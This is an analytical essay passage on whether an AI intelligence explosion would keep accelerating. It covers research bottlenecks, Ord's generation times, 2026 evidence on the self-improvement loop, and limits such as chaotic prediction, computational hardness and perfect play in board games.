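According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. If Erdil and Barnett mean that progress would stop accelerating by then, their disagreement with Davidson and Houlden is small, because lowering r from 1.2 to 1.1 is enough to end acceleration after one order of magnitude. If they mean that software would stop improving by then, the two pairs disagree by several orders of magnitude.

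In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett dispute the popular view that AI will affect the economy mainly by automating research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Barnett has since named "data and compute bottlenecks" as the obstacles to self-improvement. Those bottlenecks would most affect the weakest part of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which treats research as a product of labour and computing power, so that extra labour always helps. With computing power fixed, 100 times as much labour gives 10 times as much research, and a million times as much labour gives 1,000 times as much. If every new idea needed an experiment of a certain size, extra labour would soon add nothing because researchers would be waiting for computers.

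Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. These arguments make a complete standstill after one order of magnitude unlikely. They are less convincing for ten orders of magnitude, because some methods work only at a large scale, and nobody can discover that from small experiments alone.

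### The time each generation takes

Growth could also stop accelerating because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. Ord calls the time from one AI system to an improved successor the generation time. He shows that most growth formulas hide its importance by treating improvement as continuous, when developers have to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next.

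If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so capability can't become infinite by any given date, even if the improvements grow enormously. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, as Solomonoff's do. Times of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, add up to about 20 months, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, grows without limit.

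Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and better methods for the main stage of training take months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but these are a small part of what makes it capable, so the gains from improving them alone would soon run out. Eth and Davidson point out that developers can use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better system. Ord accepts that this could shorten generations considerably but expects generation times to reach some minimum.

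A minimum generation time limits how fast the machines improve, but not how far. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a month, the machines' level would no longer become infinite after four years. The first five doublings would still take almost four years, and each one after that would take a month. The machines would reach a thousand times their starting level after 4.3 years and a million times after 5.1 years, instead of just before the end of the fourth year.

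Ord suggests that an explosion might therefore go through these phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generations get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. Generations can't get any shorter. Growth stops accelerating but continues exponentially at a much faster pace than before.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

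In Ord's account, most of the gains in capability could come after acceleration ends, during a phase of steady exponential growth. Davidson and Houlden's simulation has no such phase, because r keeps falling and progress begins to slow as soon as it stops accelerating. The difference greatly affects how capable machines become, since ten doublings a year for two years would make them a million times as capable, by whatever measure is doubling, without any acceleration. Ord presents his phases as plausible rather than as a forecast. They require each generation to improve on the last by about the same proportion until the ceiling is near, which is a more optimistic assumption than an r that falls from the start.

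### Whether the loop sustained itself in 2026

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so economists can try to estimate how strong the loop is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, break it into steps and estimate each step's elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Roughly, if a 10 percent improvement in AI leads to a further 3 percent improvement, the effect dies away, but if it leads to a further 12 percent, each round of improvement is larger than the last. In what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

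Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write in a post for METR (2026) that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, which has caused a lot of confusion. Ord, for example, applies the term even when people still do almost all the work. Recursive self-improvement in that sense has clearly begun, but the loop may still be too weak to keep accelerating without human help and more computing power.

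Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the loop might stay weak because adding more AI agents to a problem brings more waste and repetition. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development but that this friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Davidson and Houlden already allow for much of this friction. In their middle case, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress only 23 percent faster, so the disagreement is about how much friction there is.

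Anthropic found that its capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A self-reinforcing loop could cause this, but so could a one-off gain from giving researchers better tools, or more spending on computers. Ord warns that growth rates measured over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may change at levels nobody has reached yet. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite even if the pattern continued.

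Ord suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the longest stages of training. Steadily shorter generations would suggest that growth could keep accelerating. If generations stopped getting shorter while AI was doing nearly all the research, acceleration would probably soon end, though AI might still become much more capable.

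## Problems on which extra intelligence stops helping

Some problems can't be solved much better than people or existing programs already solve them, so a machine could keep getting better at reasoning and gain almost nothing on them. If most important problems are like that, extra intelligence stops being useful above some level, even if software and chips could improve much further.

### Errors that grow with distance

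Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2016 reply to Bostrom that limits on prediction place "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions". He reasons that an intelligent decision depends on predicting what each option would lead to. The world is too complex to simulate exactly, so any predictor has to use a simplified model, and the model's errors grow as it looks further ahead. Reducing them takes exponentially more computing, and past some point the forecast is useless. Lawrence compares this to machine tools, which can make parts far more precisely than a human hand but never with infinite precision. The 2016 preprint of Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes Lawrence's conclusion and adds that many predictions also need exponentially more measurements to reach further ahead.

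Each extra day of weather forecasting requires a proportional increase in the precision of measurements. If small errors in measuring the atmosphere double every two days, forecasters must halve their initial error to see two days further with the same accuracy. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then add only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more precise would add about 40.

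Even that is probably too generous. Errors about small things, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors about whole storm systems, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less than the one before. These gains may add up to only a finite total, as in Walsh's halving series. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks. If they are right, no forecaster, however intelligent, could predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year.

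The argument shows that prediction has a limit, but not how close people are to it. Lawrence agrees with Bostrom that machines will probably far surpass humans before reaching that limit, though he doubts the results will be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggests.

### Sotala's reply

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala 2017), the revised version of the paper, accepts that prediction has limits but argues that there is no reason to think humans are near them. The size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the slowness of neurons all restrict human intelligence, but these constraints are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level where the constraints stopped the brain. Like Chalmers's similar argument, this counts only against a limit just above human level.

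Sotala also argues that a machine could do well without seeing far ahead. He thinks no machine or person can make a single plan that covers every possibility. But expert players of most games win by responding better as the game develops, rather than by working out a winning strategy before the first move. A general who can see one day further ahead than the enemy, and makes a new plan every morning, has an advantage even if neither side can foresee how the war will end. Limits on prediction therefore restrict a machine's knowledge of the future more than its lead over people.

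The preprint of the paper concludes that the limits of prediction hardly restrict what AI could do in practice, and that an AI might take over within days or weeks. The revised version's conclusion leaves out both claims and instead says there is a reasonable chance that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains. The evidence supports this weaker claim much better.

### What the superforecasters show

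Some of that evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Greece would still be in the European Union on 1 June 2012. The project called its best participants superforecasters, though most had no special expertise in the subjects.

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. Sotala reports, from Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner, that superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year and the other participants 0.37. If every forecaster's probabilities were well calibrated, this would be roughly the difference between being right 85 percent of the time and 76 percent. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days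 away than the others were about events 100 days away. (A newspaper report that they beat professional analysts with access to secret data is weaker evidence, because it rests on one unnamed participant.)

The preprint uses the longer horizon to argue that better foresight needn't take exponentially more work. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than everyone else. The preprint also describes a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. He overestimated how fast unemployment would rise because he hadn't allowed for the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories, and adding that one factor might have improved his model a lot. According to research that Sotala cites, people can follow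 only about three causes through six steps in their heads, while computer models already handle thousands of variables.

The superforecasters' better results are good evidence that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit on accuracy, but much weaker evidence of how far a machine could surpass the best forecasters. The superforecasters had mostly the same public information as everyone else and used it better. That kind of gain is limited, because even a perfect reasoner who had learned everything useful from the available information would need new information to improve.

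There is also limited room to improve on these scores. Superforecasters beat guessing by 0.25, and a machine that knew every outcome in advance would have beaten it by 0.5. A real machine would do less well, because some events are still undecided when the forecast is made. If the best possible forecast for every question were 90 percent, nobody could expect to score below 0.18, where 0 is perfect.

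Sotala gives other evidence that intelligence keeps helping at the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1 percent on ability tests when they were young. In the highest-scoring quarter of that group, 32 percent earned doctorates and 3 percent got tenure at a leading American university, compared with 20 percent and 0.4 percent in the lowest-scoring quarter. But tenured posts are limited, so a small lead over rivals can greatly improve someone's chance of getting one, and the gap in tenure rates doesn't show that the top quarter's research was seven or eight times better.

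Tests of AI forecasters are more direct evidence about machines. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still outperformed the best AI model on its ForecastBench test, scoring 0.081 against 0.101. ForecastBench uses a version of the Brier score, on which lower is better and guessing gets 0.25. The institute projected from the trend that AI would match superforecasters in about November 2026. In weather forecasting, the European centre ECMWF began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The AI model was up to 20 percent more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy.

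These results suggest that AI can match the best human forecasters, but they were too close to the human level to show where progress stops. Results will be more informative after machines overtake superforecasters. If the machines' forecasting scores then level off while they keep improving at mathematics, Lawrence's limit is probably the reason.

Where the limit lies also depends on what forecasters know and can measure. An earlier study by Tetlock found that experts were no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts, and the preprint quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein as concluding that the task is impossible. But weather forecasting was also mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. A machine might find patterns in politics that people have missed, and even when it couldn't foresee a surprise, it might predict the consequences better than any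 person could.

### Hutter on speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter questions whether faster thinking would make machines more intelligent. He imagines a society of intelligent programs in a virtual world, running on computers that keep getting faster. If the programs and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice no change in their own lives and only see the outside world slow down.

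People outside the virtual world would see events in it speed up until they could no longer follow them. For a while they could record everything and replay it slowly, but the replay would fall further and further behind. The programs would also have good reasons to compress their information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter concludes that there might be a speed explosion that nobody, inside or outside, would experience as an intelligence explosion. It could still be dangerous, because if the virtual world grew by turning more and more matter into computers, people would have to compete with it for resources and would probably lose.

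A program that speeds up while its surroundings don't is a better model of an AI in the real world. It has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. A doctor who thinks 1,000 times faster than her colleagues has 1,000 times as long to study a blood test, but the test contains no more information for her than for them.

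Hutter then considers whether intelligence has a maximum, using a formal measure he developed with the AI researcher Shane Legg. The measure defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its average performance across every environment it might face, with simple environments counting for more. An environment's weight halves with each bit added to the shortest program that describes it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest score belongs to a theoretical agent called AIXI, which always makes the best decision given what it has observed. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so real machines could only approach its score.

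Taken literally, a maximum intelligence score of 1 rules out an explosion. If people scored 0.5, no machine could ever be more than twice as intelligent. Hutter is not convinced, because among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide who survives, just as a fraction of a second decides a race. He doubts that humans are already near the maximum but says he can't rule it out.

The maximum score is weak evidence of a limit on what machines could do, because any average of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. An environment that takes 20 more bits to describe also gets about a millionth of the weight, so a machine could become vastly better at complicated problems without its score changing noticeably. The length of a description depends on the programming language, so changing the language could change which of two agents scores higher.

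### Problems that are too hard for any computer

Some problems require so much more work as they grow that faster computers hardly help. If a problem with n parts takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle ten more parts in the same time, and one a billion times faster can handle thirty more. Walsh argues that even exponential progress in AI would do little to solve the hardest problems of this kind. Other problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

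In practice, people settle for a good answer instead of the best one. Walsh replies that the quality of these approximations is also limited. Suppose a planner has a long list of conditions, each met if at least one of three different yes-or-no choices goes the right way. Choosing at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Computer scientists have proved that, unless a very widely believed conjecture is false, no fast method can guarantee noticeably more on every such list, even when all the conditions can be met.

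Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to its limits, but little reason to think that the limits are far away. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answers that they may be so far off that machines never reach them in practice, in which case progress would still look like an explosion to us. Yampolskiy, who had made several of Walsh's arguments himself two years earlier, adds that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

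That seems right, because nobody can solve undecidable problems and people are intelligent anyway. Yampolskiy is less convincing when he says that other kinds of computer, such as quantum computers, would avoid most of these limits. Quantum computers can't solve undecidable problems, and nobody has found a way for them to solve the hardest search problems quickly. He also doesn't estimate how far away the limits are, so his reply gives a reason to doubt that the ceiling is nearby, but doesn't show that it is high.

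A problem can also be hard in theory but leave little room for improvement in practice. Finding the shortest route through a large number of towns is famously hard, but for a standard test with about 1.9 million places around the world, researchers have found a route that is provably less than 0.05 percent longer than the shortest one. No planner, however intelligent, could shorten that route by more than 0.05 percent.

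### Perfect play

Skill at a board game can't exceed perfect play, which an ordinary adult can reach in tic-tac-toe. Hutter points out that in a world containing only that game, intelligence couldn't explode however fast the players thought.

Checkers has a huge number of positions, but its best human player was already close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten games in about forty years, and in 1994 he drew the first six games of a match against the program Chinook before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007, Chinook's developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Yampolskiy uses checkers as an example of a problem on which no further improvement is possible once it has been solved.

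Chess leaves more room above the best humans. One of the main computer rating lists puts the strongest programs at around 3,650, about 770 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. If the two ratings were on the same scale, a program that strong would be favored over him by about 80 to 1. Its rating would also exceed 3,600, Regan's estimate for perfect play, so either that estimate is too low or the scales don't match.

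From the normal starting position, the best chess programs now draw nearly all their games with each other, so organisers of computer tournaments use unbalanced openings to get more decisive results. This suggests that the programs play almost perfectly, at least if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe. But nobody can check this directly, because computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer pieces. In one of those positions, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

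Go programs may still be a long way from perfect play. In DeepMind's 2017 ratings, AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which implies odds of about 4,000 to 1 in its favor in a game between them. Those ratings came largely from games between programs, so they probably exaggerate its lead over people. Still, in 2018 the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, after giving him a head start of two stones. In 2023, an amateur won 14 of 15 games against a top program using a trick that another program had discovered. A perfect player would have no such weakness, so the program he beat was short of perfect play.

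Even perfect play doesn't always achieve the best possible results against an opponent who makes mistakes. Special versions of the chess program Leela have beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight, although a perfect opponent would easily win from that position. A program that has stopped improving at chess can therefore still get better at beating people by learning which mistakes they are likely to make.

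### Where the gains would run out

Extra intelligence stops helping soonest on tasks where people or existing programs are already close to the best possible result, or where the information needed to do better doesn't exist yet.

| Task | What sets the limit | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Perfect play | Almost none above the best human |
| Planning a long route | The shortest route | Less than 0.05 percent beyond existing programs, in the largest test |
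| Chess | Perfect play | Large above the best human, probably small above programs |
| Go | Perfect play | At least two stones above the best humans, total unknown |
| Daily weather | Errors that grow with time | Little beyond about two weeks ahead |
| World events up to a year away | Chance and missing information | At most twice the superforecasters' lead over guessing |
| Mathematics, software and engineering | No known limit close to human level | Unknown, possibly very large |

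The last row matters most for an intelligence explosion. In mathematics, there is always a harder theorem to prove, and a better program or machine often makes a still better one possible. Sotala thinks AI could master fields such as mathematics and software security largely by studying existing material, while physics would probably need new experiments. AI research needs both study and experiments, because someone has to test each new design. But designing a better chip or learning method doesn't require predicting the weather or next year's elections, so Lawrence's limit would do little to stop machines from improving themselves.

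Unpredictability would affect what the improved machines could do more than how intelligent they became. They might be far beyond any human at mathematics and engineering and still be little better than today's forecasters at predicting the weather a month ahead. In business, politics or war, their opponents would also face uncertainty that thinking can't remove, so even a small lead in foresight could be a large advantage.
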